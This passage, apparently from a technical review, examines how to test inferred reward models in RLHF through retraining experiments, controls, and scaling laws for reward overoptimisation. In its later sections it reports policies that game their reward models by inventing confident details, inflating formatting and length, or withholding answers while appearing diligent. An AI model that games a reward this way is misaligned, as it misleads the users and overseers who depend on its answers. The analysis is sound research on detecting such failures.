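Some errors in the inferred reward can help training. Suppose A is the worst response and C the best, and the reference policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.69, 0.30 and 0.01. Because B is common and better than average, its logit at first rises 12 times as fast as C's, and the policy can get stuck giving B. Scoring B as low as A would prevent this. Shang and colleagues saw this effect when they trained a small Qwen model to satisfy two constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while giving credit only for satisfying both could teach it both.

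They used this analysis to adjust accuracy, ignoring a wrong ranking if the worse response still scored below the policy's average, since training is unlikely to make such a response more probable. Across 13 reward models and four language models, the adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than plain accuracy. However, its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

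More specialised tests have had mixed success. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, had a rank correlation of 0.37 with PPO results, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two earlier benchmarks. The reported rank correlations are all multiples of 1/35, which suggests that six reward models were compared, and with so few models 0.37 could easily be chance. *R-Align* (2026) reports a much stronger result for generative reward models. Accuracy alone predicted RLHF results poorly, but on one benchmark, a score that also required the model's written reasons to be sound had a correlation of 0.947 with RLHF results. This score cannot be calculated for a reward model that outputs only a number.

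## Retraining on the inferred reward and comparing the policies

In a retraining test, the researcher trains one fresh policy on the inferred reward and another on the true reward, then compares them. Measures such as accuracy and STARC distance depend on which responses the researcher tests, whereas here the policy finds the responses during training. If the inferred reward overrates a strange reply that the policy can find, the policy tends to give that reply more and more often, and the policy's true reward falls.

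### Running the test

1. Fit the inferred reward and freeze it.
2. Return to the model from which the expert policy started.
3. Train it on the true reward with several random seeds.
4. Train it on the inferred reward with the same prompts, settings and seeds.
5. Repeat the training with a deliberately poor reward, and fine-tune another copy to imitate the expert's outputs.
6. Score every resulting policy on prompts that none of them saw in training.

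Joselowitz and colleagues and *Learning from Failures* both used parts of this procedure on their toxicity rewards.

The policy has to be trained from scratch because many methods train the reward and a policy together, and that policy can behave well even if the final reward could not train another. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They learned rewards from a fixed number of synthetic comparisons and varied how long the first policy trained between batches. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. When the first policy trained longer between batches, it ran better, but the new policies did worse.

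McKinney and colleagues suggest that a well-trained first policy produces almost only clips of good running, so the reward model has little data on how to get from flailing to running, which a new policy needs to learn. In a second task, where the agent had to stay inside a room, some new policies scored almost nothing because the reward model mistakenly gave high scores to places the first policy rarely visited. Averaging five reward models fixed this, although it made no difference to the first policy.

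#### Matching the scale

Using the same settings for both runs can make an accurate inferred reward look wrong, because behaviour determines a reward only up to its scale. Suppose the true rewards of replies A, B and C are 0, 10 and 20, and the expert trained at $\beta = 10$. A researcher infers rewards of 0, 1 and 2, which are exactly the true rewards divided by $\beta$. Retraining on them at $\beta = 10$ gives a policy with an average true reward of 7.6, compared with 7.0 for the starting model and 13.5 for the expert. Retraining at $\beta = 1$ reproduces the expert exactly.

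In an experiment, the researcher can rescale the inferred reward so that its scores vary as much as the true reward's on the starting model's responses. The researcher can instead adjust $\beta$ in each run until both runs reach the same KL divergence.

#### How many seeds

Results from a few training seeds can be misleading. Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *LocusRL*, trained a language model to play Connect Four with and without an extra reward for individual moves. Over three seeds, the extra reward lowered the win rate by 5.6 percentage points, but the whole drop came from one seed. Over seven more seeds, the effect ranged from −17 to +17 points and averaged −0.2. Playing more games with the same trained policies would not have revealed this, because the variation came from training.

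Training can also fail completely on some seeds and not on others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, describes an experiment in which policies trained against a language-model judge collapsed on 5 of 10 seeds, mostly into giving empty answers. If half of all seeds collapse, an experiment with three seeds has a one-in-eight chance of showing no collapse.

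Several runs on the true reward also provide a baseline, because two runs on the same reward end with somewhat different policies. The distance between those policies indicates how close to the expert a policy trained on a perfectly inferred reward could be expected to get.

#### A poor reward and an imitator

Some models improve whatever the reward is. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, though other model families did not benefit. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes that such gains can arise when a prompt draws out useful behaviour the model already has and some random updates then reinforce it. In one of its experiments, which used random tokens as training inputs and random rewards, the results depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics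 problem came before the tokens. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%.

Training a model like Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a worthless inferred reward would produce most of the improvement that a good one would. A simple control is to shuffle the inferred scores among the responses before retraining, which keeps the scores' scale but removes their information about the responses.

Reversing the sign of the reward is a less useful control. Luan and colleagues also trained Connect Four players, which won 57.2% of their games when trained on the final result alone. Players won 46.7% when a rule-based reward for individual moves was added, and 2.8% when that reward was added with its sign reversed. A researcher who compared only the last two figures would wrongly conclude that the reward was very helpful.

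The imitation control tests whether the inferred reward was needed. With unlimited samples from the expert in the three-reply example, ordinary fine-tuning would learn to give A, B and C with probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, without an inferred reward. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out that fine-tuning on demonstrations and inferring a reward from them can share one objective, but that inferring a reward also requires the policy to be optimal for some reward. For single replies, that requirement excludes no policy if the reward can be any function, since every policy is optimal for its own log-ratio. An inferred reward can do better than imitation only if its form is restricted to suit the task, or if the researcher uses it where imitation is not possible, such as on a model that cannot yet produce anything like the expert's answers.

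#### Three outcomes to compare

The researcher compares the policies' average true reward, their distance from the expert policy, and their behaviour on held-out prompts. A policy can match the expert on one of these measures and differ on another. In the earlier example, an apology had no effect on the true reward, but the expert had drifted towards apologising and gave reply C with an apology 40% of the time and without one 13% of the time. A policy trained perfectly on the true reward would give each form 26.5% of the time. It would earn exactly the same average true reward as the expert but be 0.08 nats away from the expert policy.

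Reading the outputs matters as well, because a narrow true reward can miss obvious failures. An empty reply is never toxic.

### The Alignment Auditor

The Alignment Auditor (Bou et al., ICLR 2026) infers a distribution of rewards from a model's behaviour and then retrains on the average of that distribution. The researchers used six small language models from the Pythia, SmolLM and Llama families, with 70 million to about 1 billion parameters. The true reward was the negative of a toxicity classifier's score, and they trained the expert models on it using PPO with a KL penalty. Before this training, 12% to 26% of the models' continuations of high-risk prompts were toxic. Afterwards, 2% or less were toxic for most of the models.

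For each prompt, the researchers collected one continuation of about 20 tokens from the expert and one from the model before RLHF. These are real outputs from a successful RLHF run, which Joselowitz and colleagues did not have in their final experiments.

#### A distribution over reward weights

The inferred reward is a weighted sum, $R_\theta(o) = \theta \cdot \phi(o)$. The features $\phi(o)$ are a language model's internal representation of the output $o$, averaged over its tokens and standardised. Before seeing any data, the researchers assume that each weight in $\theta$ comes from a normal distribution centred on zero. They then treat the expert's output as the winner of a Bradley–Terry comparison:

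$$P(o^+ \succ o^- \mid \theta) = \sigma\big(\alpha\, \theta \cdot (\phi(o^+) - \phi(o^-))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed constant. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the distribution of weights given the data. The exact posterior has no simple formula, so the researchers approximate it with a separate normal distribution for each weight. They choose the means and variances that maximise

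$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\big[\log P(\text{data} \mid \theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{prior})$$

where $q$ is the approximation. The first term favours weights that explain the comparisons, and the second keeps $q$ near the prior.

They split the pairs into five equal rounds. Each round starts from the previous round's posterior and runs 3,000 optimisation steps on new pairs. They measure the remaining ambiguity by the log determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, which here is the sum of the weights' log variances. This sum falls as the posterior narrows.

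#### Retraining results

The researchers then ran PPO five times per condition, using the posterior mean from each round as the reward. With the rewards from rounds 2 to 5, mean reward and KL divergence changed over training in nearly the same way as with the true reward, and toxicity on held-out prompts fell by a similar amount.

Training on the round-1 reward was unstable, final toxicity was worse, and the text was incoherent. Llama-3.2-1B completed one prompt with "Edit. And" and another with "Mcument?)". With rewards from round 2 onwards, the model's continuations were fluent and mostly on topic.

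This is good evidence that a simple linear reward, inferred from a model's outputs alone, can replace a toxicity classifier in training. The failure in round 1 strengthens the evidence because it serves as a poor-reward control, showing that not just any reward would have worked. The experiment had no imitation control, so it cannot establish that inferring a reward did better than copying the expert.

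The broken text also shows how little the true reward covers. "Edit. And" is not toxic, so the true reward would probably give it a high score too. When the policy was trained on the true reward, the text stayed readable mainly because of the KL penalty and the limited length of training.

#### Why the later rounds did better

Bou and colleagues attribute the improvement after round 1 to the narrowing of the posterior. But the PPO runs used only the posterior's mean, so its width cannot have affected them directly. The mean must have improved, and more data and training would explain that more simply. By round 2, the reward had been trained on twice as many pairs and for twice as many optimisation steps as in round 1. By round 5, both numbers were five times as high as in round 1.

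A useful control would be to fit a single reward to all the pairs at once, with 15,000 steps and an ordinary penalty on large weights, and then retrain the policy on that reward. If this worked as well as retraining on the round-5 reward, the rounds and the posterior would have contributed nothing to the policy.

A narrower posterior is not evidence of a better reward either, because this kind of posterior narrows whatever the data contain. When the optimisation of a round has converged, the variance $\sigma_j^2$ of weight $j$ satisfies

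$$\frac{1}{\sigma_j^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_{0,j}^2} + \alpha^2 \sum_i (\Delta\phi_{ij})^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]$$

where $\sigma_{0,j}^2$ is the variance before the round, $\Delta\phi_{ij}$ is the difference in feature $j$ between the two outputs of pair $i$, and $p_i$ is the predicted chance that the expert's output wins. No term in the sum can be negative, so each round either narrows the distribution of a weight or leaves it alone. Bou and colleagues propose to treat any widening as a sign of conflicting data or a misspecified reward, but a converged fit can never widen.

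Suppose the reward has a single weight with a prior standard deviation of 1, $\alpha = 1$, and the feature differs by 1 between the two outputs in each of 100 pairs. If the output with more of the feature wins 73 of them, the posterior's standard deviation is about 0.22. If coin tosses decide the winners, it is about 0.20. Random labels narrow the posterior slightly more than informative ones do because $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$.

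The researchers also compared the five rounds with a single round on Llama-3.2-1B. The log-determinant was −897 after five rounds and −196 after one, which they describe as a dramatic reduction in the volume of possible rewards. But that volume covers many weights. If there is one weight for each of the 2,048 dimensions of the model's internal representation, the typical standard deviation of a weight was only 16% smaller after five rounds than after one. Pairwise accuracy was no better after five rounds (75.2%) than after one (76.0%).

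If the single round used all the pairs, exact Bayesian updating would have given the same posterior in one round or several, so the difference must come from the approximation or the extra optimisation steps. If it used only a fifth of the pairs, more data would explain the difference.

The log-determinant is equally misleading for comparing models. It was −1,285 for Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model that the researchers used to test reward inference but not retraining. They take this as a sign that rewards become easier to identify with scale. But Llama-3.1-8B's representation has twice as many dimensions as the smaller model's, and its typical standard deviation works out at 0.85, compared with 0.80 for the smaller model.

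The larger model gave a better toxicity classifier, with an AUC on single texts of 0.92 compared with the smaller model's 0.83. On a second task, where the true reward was a helpfulness model, AUC was 0.70 at both sizes and pairwise accuracy was about 73%. The researchers did not report retraining on the helpfulness rewards, so the evidence that the method can train a policy comes entirely from the toxicity task.

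#### Checks on uncertainty

The posterior has a practical use if it can warn a researcher when a score is unreliable. Bou and colleagues split the uncertainty in a prediction into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathcal{H}\big[p(y \mid o)\big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,\mathcal{H}\big[p(y \mid o, \theta)\big]}_{\text{ambiguous text}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{I}(\theta; y \mid o)}_{\text{uncertain reward}}$$

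Here $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy and $y$ is the predicted label. The last term, the mutual information between the weights and the label, is large when different plausible rewards predict different labels. More data should reduce this term, but not the uncertainty that comes from text that is itself ambiguous.

They tested the warnings by inserting irrelevant keywords into some prompts and trying to identify the affected outputs. The variance of the inferred reward identified them with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.71 for the average reward. The toxicity classifier was little better than chance.

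The variance was also almost perfectly correlated, at 0.989, with how far an output's features were from those of the training data. The researchers conclude that the reward model is aware of its own uncertainty, but the correlation mostly follows from the formula. The variance of a weighted sum with independent weights is

$$\mathrm{Var}[R(o)] = \sum_j \sigma_j^2\, \phi_j(o)^2$$

When the $\sigma_j$ are all similar, the variance is proportional to the squared distance of the features from their average. It therefore detects unusual text, and would do so even if the inferred reward were wrong everywhere. A bad response with features close to the average would not have a high variance.

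A more basic problem with the calibration figures for pairs is that the Brier score and the accuracy cannot both describe the same predictions. Bou and colleagues report a Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, of 0.053 for Llama-3.2-1B. But the model ranked 24.8% of pairs wrongly, and in each of those it gave the true winner a probability below 50%, which is a squared error above 0.25. Those errors alone would bring the Brier score to at least 0.062. The researchers may have recalibrated the probabilities between the two measurements.

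### Policy recovery in IR³

Beigi and colleagues ran the retraining test on a larger model, Llama-2-7B, and included an imitation control. Five existing reward models each served as the true reward. For each one, they used their contrastive loss to fit a 98-million-parameter reward network to 50,000 sets of responses. They then trained a new policy on the inferred reward, with three seeds and the same PPO settings that had produced the expert.

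| True reward | Rank correlation | Pairwise accuracy | Overlap in top 10% | KL from expert | True reward lost | Win rate against expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Ultra | 0.89 | 87.8% | 93.2% | 0.021 | 0.06 | 49.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 92.5% | 0.023 | 0.10 | 48.9% |
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 91.4% | 0.025 | 0.13 | 48.5% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 90.8% | 0.028 | 0.16 | 47.8% |
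| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 88.9% | 0.034 | 0.26 | 45.8% |

The rank correlations, 0.81 to 0.89, are strong evidence that the inferred rewards order sampled responses much as the true ones do. The overlap figures are evidence that this also holds for the best responses in the sample, where a mistake would affect training most. Neither measure covers responses that the models rarely or never produced.

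The policy trained on the most accurately recovered reward was also the closest to its expert, and the order is the same in every column. We would expect this if reward accuracy drives policy recovery, but with five rewards and overlapping margins of error, the evidence is only suggestive.

The win rates come from GPT-4's comparisons of the new policy's answers with the expert's. A rate near 50% means that GPT-4 rated the two about equally good, which is useful because its preferences are separate from the true reward. The answers may still differ, since two policies with completely different styles could each win half the time.

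The new policies also scored within 0.6 points of their experts on general knowledge and school mathematics. Retraining therefore did no unusual damage to other abilities, though these scores are weak evidence about the reward.

#### Comparison with imitation and DPO

The next comparison sets the inferred reward against methods that reproduce the expert without a separate reward model.

| Policy | KL from expert | True reward | Share of the expert's gain | Win rate against expert |
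|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.046 | 2.15 | 0% | 18.2% |
| Imitation of the expert | 0.044 | 3.78 | 68% | 38.5% |
| PPO on the inferred reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 94% | 48.1% |
| DPO | 0.018 | 4.52 | 99% | 49.6% |
| Expert | 0 | 4.55 | 100% | 50.0% |

The policy gained 2.26 of a possible 2.40 in true reward, or 94%, slightly less than the 96% to 99% that Beigi and colleagues state in their text. This gain is the most relevant number in the table for a developer who wants a substitute for a lost reward model.

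The policy's KL divergence from the expert fell by only about half, from 0.046 to 0.024 nats. These figures are almost certainly averages per token. If 0.046 nats were the divergence between complete responses, the probability of any event could differ by at most about 15 percentage points between the starting model and the expert. The starting model would then win at least 35% of its comparisons with the expert, but it won only 18%. At 0.024 nats per token, the divergence over a 200-token answer is 4.8 nats, which is substantial.

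Some of that distance is unavoidable, because a second PPO run on the true reward would not reproduce the expert policy exactly either. Beigi and colleagues did not report such a run, and the zero in the last row is the expert's distance from itself. Without a repeat run, we can't tell whether the 0.024 comes from errors in the inferred reward or from ordinary variation between runs.

IR³ is meant to explain the whole change that RLHF made, including accidental habits. Distance from the expert is a better test of this than true reward, because a policy could recover almost all of the true reward while missing every habit that doesn't affect it.

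Imitation did much worse than the inferred reward, but the comparison may not have been fair. Fine-tuning on the expert's outputs should move a model towards the expert, yet the KL divergence barely changed while the win rate doubled. This may be partly because fine-tuning mainly penalises a model for missing things the expert writes, whereas the reported divergence penalises it for writing things the expert would not. The imitation model may also have needed more training.

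DPO is the more demanding comparison, and it did slightly better than the inferred reward on all three measures. It trained on the expert's outputs as preferred responses and the starting model's as rejected ones. With unlimited pairs and $\beta = 1$, the optimal DPO policy is the expert. Reproducing the expert's behaviour therefore did not require an explicit reward. Beigi and colleagues accept this, but value their reward network because they can break its score down into features and look for the ones responsible for bad behaviour.

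#### How much data the method needs

Recovery depended on the amount of data. With 5,000 sets of responses instead of 50,000, the rank correlation with the true reward fell from 0.89 to 0.79, and the retrained policy's KL divergence from the expert rose from 0.021 to 0.058. (The paper's prose gives both divergences as ten times larger.) The starting model's divergence was 0.046, so training on the weaker reward seems to have left the policy further from the expert than it started. Only retraining revealed this problem, because a correlation of 0.79 looks fairly good by itself.

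Using more than 50,000 sets or a larger reward network hardly helped. A loss that needed less compute, with one response from the starting model instead of four, still gave a correlation of 0.86.

### What passing the test establishes

An inferred reward passes if training on it gives about as much true reward as training on the true reward, and clearly more than the controls. It can then replace the true reward for that starting model, those prompts and that amount of training. The controls are worth checking first, because training on the true reward had so little effect on Joselowitz and colleagues' larger model that almost any reward would have matched it.

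Passing the test does not show that the expert was trained on the inferred reward, or on any reward. A researcher could estimate the log-ratio of a model fine-tuned only on recorded conversations and use it to retrain a close copy of that model. The test would succeed even though the original training involved no reward.

Even when a true reward exists, a learned reward that is quite different from it can pass this test. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes reward models trained in simple grid worlds to predict the true reward of each step that an expert policy took. One learned reward was very different from the true one, and adding a second goal to the grid distorted its scores. PPO agents trained on it still did well. But the researchers worked out that it would attract an agent to an object that destroys the goal, for which the true reward is zero. No test in the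 original grid could have exposed this, because the object was not there.

More training can expose errors that a first test misses. In the earlier example, the reward model scores only reply D wrongly, at 8 instead of −5, and the reference policy gives D once in 100,000 replies.

| Training | True reward, trained on true reward | True reward, trained on inferred reward | Probability of D, trained on inferred reward |
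|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 1.35 | 1.28 | 1.1% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 1.76 | −4.10 | 87% |

At $\beta = 1$, training on the inferred reward recovers 90% of the gain, which would pass most versions of the test. With the same reward but half the penalty, the policy ends up far worse than the starting model.

The length of training can have the same effect as the size of the penalty. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, started from hand-written rewards that agents were known to exploit. They learned a correction to each reward from preferences between the behaviour of agents trained on it and that of a reference policy. New agents trained on the repaired rewards with new seeds gave similar results, but in one environment performance got worse when the agents trained for many more steps.

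## How far an inferred reward can be optimised

An inferred reward can pass the retraining test after a short training run and fail it after a longer one. Overoptimisation begins when the inferred reward keeps rising but the true reward stops rising. A developer who knew that point in advance could stop training there, so researchers have tried to predict it from the size of the reward model, the amount of preference data and the KL divergence.

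### Two laws with a peak

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used Ouyang and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labelled the one this model scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each one, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty. They measured true reward in standard deviations above the starting policy's average.

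In both cases the true reward rose, peaked and fell while the inferred reward went on rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fitted the average true reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ reflects how much true reward early optimisation adds, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly errors reduce that gain. Each method and reward model has its own pair of constants. This $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty, which was zero in these runs.

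Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. The constants in this table are made up.

| | Best-of-n, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.2$ | Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta = 2.5$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1} = 4.48$ |
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 nats | 20 nats |
| Gain in true reward at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta = 1.25$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1} = 1.79$ |
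| KL divergence at which the gain is gone | 25 nats | 148 nats |

Best-of-n would need about 1,400 responses per prompt to reach its peak here. Beyond the divergence in the last row, the policy is worse than before any optimisation.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ law from data with $n$ up to 1,000, about 6 nats, and the law then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. The law for reinforcement learning is less well supported. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it cannot hold for very small divergences, and the researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse.

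Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the true reward and to lower it again. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted true reward against inferred reward, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak true reward.

The laws describe averages over many prompts, and single prompts are much more erratic. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a 12-million-parameter reward model ranked the answers, the best of 10 was a sponge, with an inferred reward of 0.23 and a true reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with an inferred reward of 0.90 and a true reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored well on both rewards.

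DPO has no separate reward model, but it overoptimises too. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts with DPO and two related methods, and used GPT-4's judgements in place of a true reward. Performance rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With the weakest KL constraints, it peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The reinforcement-learning law fitted these results well, but a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted them about equally well. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for a peak and decline than for either formula.

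### Why the true reward falls

Independent, normally distributed noise in the reward model cannot explain the decline, because true reward would still rise with inferred reward, as in Wen and colleagues' simple case.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. PARED's frozen reward failed this way when the policy's answers grew much longer than the demonstrations. Such failures are examples of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

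For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly as reward models grew, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ worked for all sizes, and only $\beta$ fell as reward models grew. Small changes in this $\beta$ have large effects because it sits inside an exponent in the formula for the peak. In the made-up example, lowering it from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 to 106 nats and raises the gain there from 1.79 to 3.09.

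A larger policy did not make overoptimisation worse. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher true reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and had less to gain, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between inferred and true reward was also nearly the same. The researchers tested only these two sizes.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, the constants improved with more data, but too irregularly for Gao and colleagues to state a law. Collecting new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.684, against 0.686 for a single pass and 0.693 for guessing, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655.

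### What more preference data buys

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a scaling law in which the attainable gain in true reward grows as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget in nats.

The derivation uses a deliberately simple model. Every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses are suitable for a given prompt. The starting policy does not depend on the rewards, so its expected reward is the average.

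The KL budget is one limit on how much training can raise a policy's average reward. If the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is $K$, and the reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$ under the starting policy, a standard inequality bounds the gain by $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for any $t > 0$. This bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The data set the other limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and on average at most $2pM$ of those suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others brings only the average reward. The most a policy can do is find the best of the $2pM$, and the expected maximum of $N$ independent normal variables is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above their mean. Together, and with a small correction inside the logarithm, the limits are

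$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the upper limit. If people compare every pair within a set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, the labels rank the whole set, and the policy can select the best suitable member. The logarithm of $\sqrt{M}$ is half that of $M$, so for large budgets this policy comes within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the limit.

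The returns to data are therefore very low. If we ignore $p$ and the other constants, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ from 6.9 to 13.8, which raises the attainable gain by 41%. Another thousandfold increase, to a billion, raises it by only 22%. To get the 41% improvement, the developer must also double the KL budget from 6.9 to 13.8 nats. With best-of-n, this requires increasing the number of responses per prompt from about 2,700 to 2.7 million.

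The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA as the true reward. They had it label pairs of responses from a small Qwen model, then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of those pairs. To test each reward model, they generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average true reward it could achieve. They did this without training any policies, either by using best-of-n or by giving higher-scoring responses more weight, as the formula for the optimal policy does.

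With the smallest reward model and error-free labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak true reward, compared with 80% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for a straight line in $M$. The data clearly rule out fast growth, but they do not clearly favour $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$, which explained 99.0%. When the researchers flipped about a third of the labels to imitate human inconsistency, $\log M$ fitted slightly better for the smallest model. With error-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better for the larger models. The difference matters mainly for extrapolation. Under $\log M$, every thousandfold increase in data adds the same amount, while under $\sqrt{\log M}$ the step from a million to a billion adds 77% as much as the step from a thousand to a million.

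The experiment supports the formula better than it supports the explanation. In the simple model, a policy gains only by choosing responses that people have already compared. In the experiment, every test response was new, so the reward models had to generalise from other prompts. The theory reduces this generalisation to a single number, $p$. The experiment also increased the data by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons per prompt. The curve may therefore measure the value of more varied prompts as much as that of more labels.

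The law also puts a limit on the true reward but does not predict that it will decline. In the proof, the inferred reward of a response is the best estimate of its true reward given the data, so optimising it further may not help but cannot do harm. Real reward models can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar responses, and those errors cause the decline.

### A plateau in place of a collapse

True reward does not always fall during an ordinary training run. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small Qwen and Llama policies for 600 steps with RLOO and a KL penalty of 0.005. They used one reward model from each family, matched at 79.8% accuracy. The true reward was the average score of two 8-billion-parameter reward models. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in inferred reward had no corresponding gain in true reward. True reward rose and then levelled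 off, ending 0.00 to 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

The title borrows the economist's term "rent", meaning income that isn't backed by anything of value. The researchers looked for the behaviours that produce such rent using two sets of questions, one factual and the other asking about 300 things that do not exist, such as studies, laws and novels. Arrows in the table run from the policy before reinforcement learning to the policy after it.

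| Policy and reward model | Gain with no counterpart | Invents details | Leaves factual questions unanswered | Answers them correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy, Qwen reward | 41% | 83% → 97% | 10% → 10% | 41% → 35% |
| Llama policy, Qwen reward | 61% | 95% → 100% | 21% → 10% | 35% → 30% |
| Qwen policy, Llama reward | 43% | 83% → 17% | 10% → 67% | 41% → 21% |
| Llama policy, Llama reward | 66% | 95% → 30% | 21% → 98% | 35% → 2% |

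The Qwen and Llama reward models had the same accuracy but produced nearly opposite habits in the policies trained on them. The Qwen model gave higher scores to confident, specific answers, whether or not they were true. The Llama model gave higher scores to displays of diligence, so policies trained on it typically explained how to look up an answer without giving one. These policies invented much less, but one of them almost stopped answering factual questions.

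Style also contributed to the unbacked reward. Wang and colleagues rewrote responses to remove one feature at a time and rescored them. Headings, lists and similar formatting accounted for 35% of the unbacked reward when the policy and reward model were both Qwen, but at most 4% under the Llama reward model. Lists of external resources accounted for about 5% under the Llama model. Longer responses were associated with 14% to 30% of the unbacked reward, though this estimate is a correlation and overlaps with the effect of formatting. In the most extreme case, average response length grew from 218 to 847 tokens.

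Agreeing with a user's mistake followed a different pattern, in that training left it almost unchanged. Both reward models scored a response about the same whether or not it adopted a wrong answer the user had suggested, although the true reward was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower when it did. Training pushes the policy towards faults that the reward model overrates, but not towards faults that it only fails to penalise.

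Average true reward can therefore plateau while performance on particular kinds of prompt gets much worse. The training prompts rarely included unanswerable questions, so performance on them barely affected the average.

Better reward models reduced the problem. When the researchers used best-of-64 sampling instead of training, the unbacked share of the gain was 42% with reward models fitted to 5,000 comparisons, 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

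### Does the KL penalty help?

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty affected true reward only by stopping the policy earlier. Runs with different penalties followed the same curve of true reward against KL divergence, and a heavier penalty stopped the policy at a lower divergence. At any given divergence, the penalised policies had a higher inferred reward but no higher true reward. This fits the theory, since the penalised objective favours the highest inferred reward at each divergence and does not include the true reward. The researchers warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

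Wang and colleagues, by contrast, attribute their plateau to the penalty. They base this on a few single runs, in which true reward fell by 0.067 from its peak with a penalty of 0.001 and by at most 0.007 with penalties of 0.01 and 0.05. This evidence is thin, because the fall of 0.067 lies within the range they saw at their standard penalty of 0.005, and their method reports an average fall of about 0.02 even in simulations where true reward does not fall. The standard penalty also did not keep the policies close to where they started, as they ended 112 to 261 nats away.

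The two claims can both be true, because Gao and colleagues describe true reward as a function of KL divergence, while Wang and colleagues describe it over the course of training. A penalty that only slows the policy until it stops moving would still produce a plateau over time. A run near the peak of Gao and colleagues' curve would also look flat for a long stretch, even without a penalty. In the made-up example, true reward stays within 8% of its peak from 10 to 40 nats. Comparing several runs at each penalty, at equal KL divergence, would separate these explanations.

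Limiting optimisation is still useful when nobody can observe the true reward and stop training at the right moment. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, ran RLHF with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the inferred reward. Training with a KL penalty raised the policy's true reward from 16.37 to 16.81, while training without one reduced it to 9.16. The researchers chose the best penalty weight using the true reward, which a developer could not do.

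### Heavy-tailed errors

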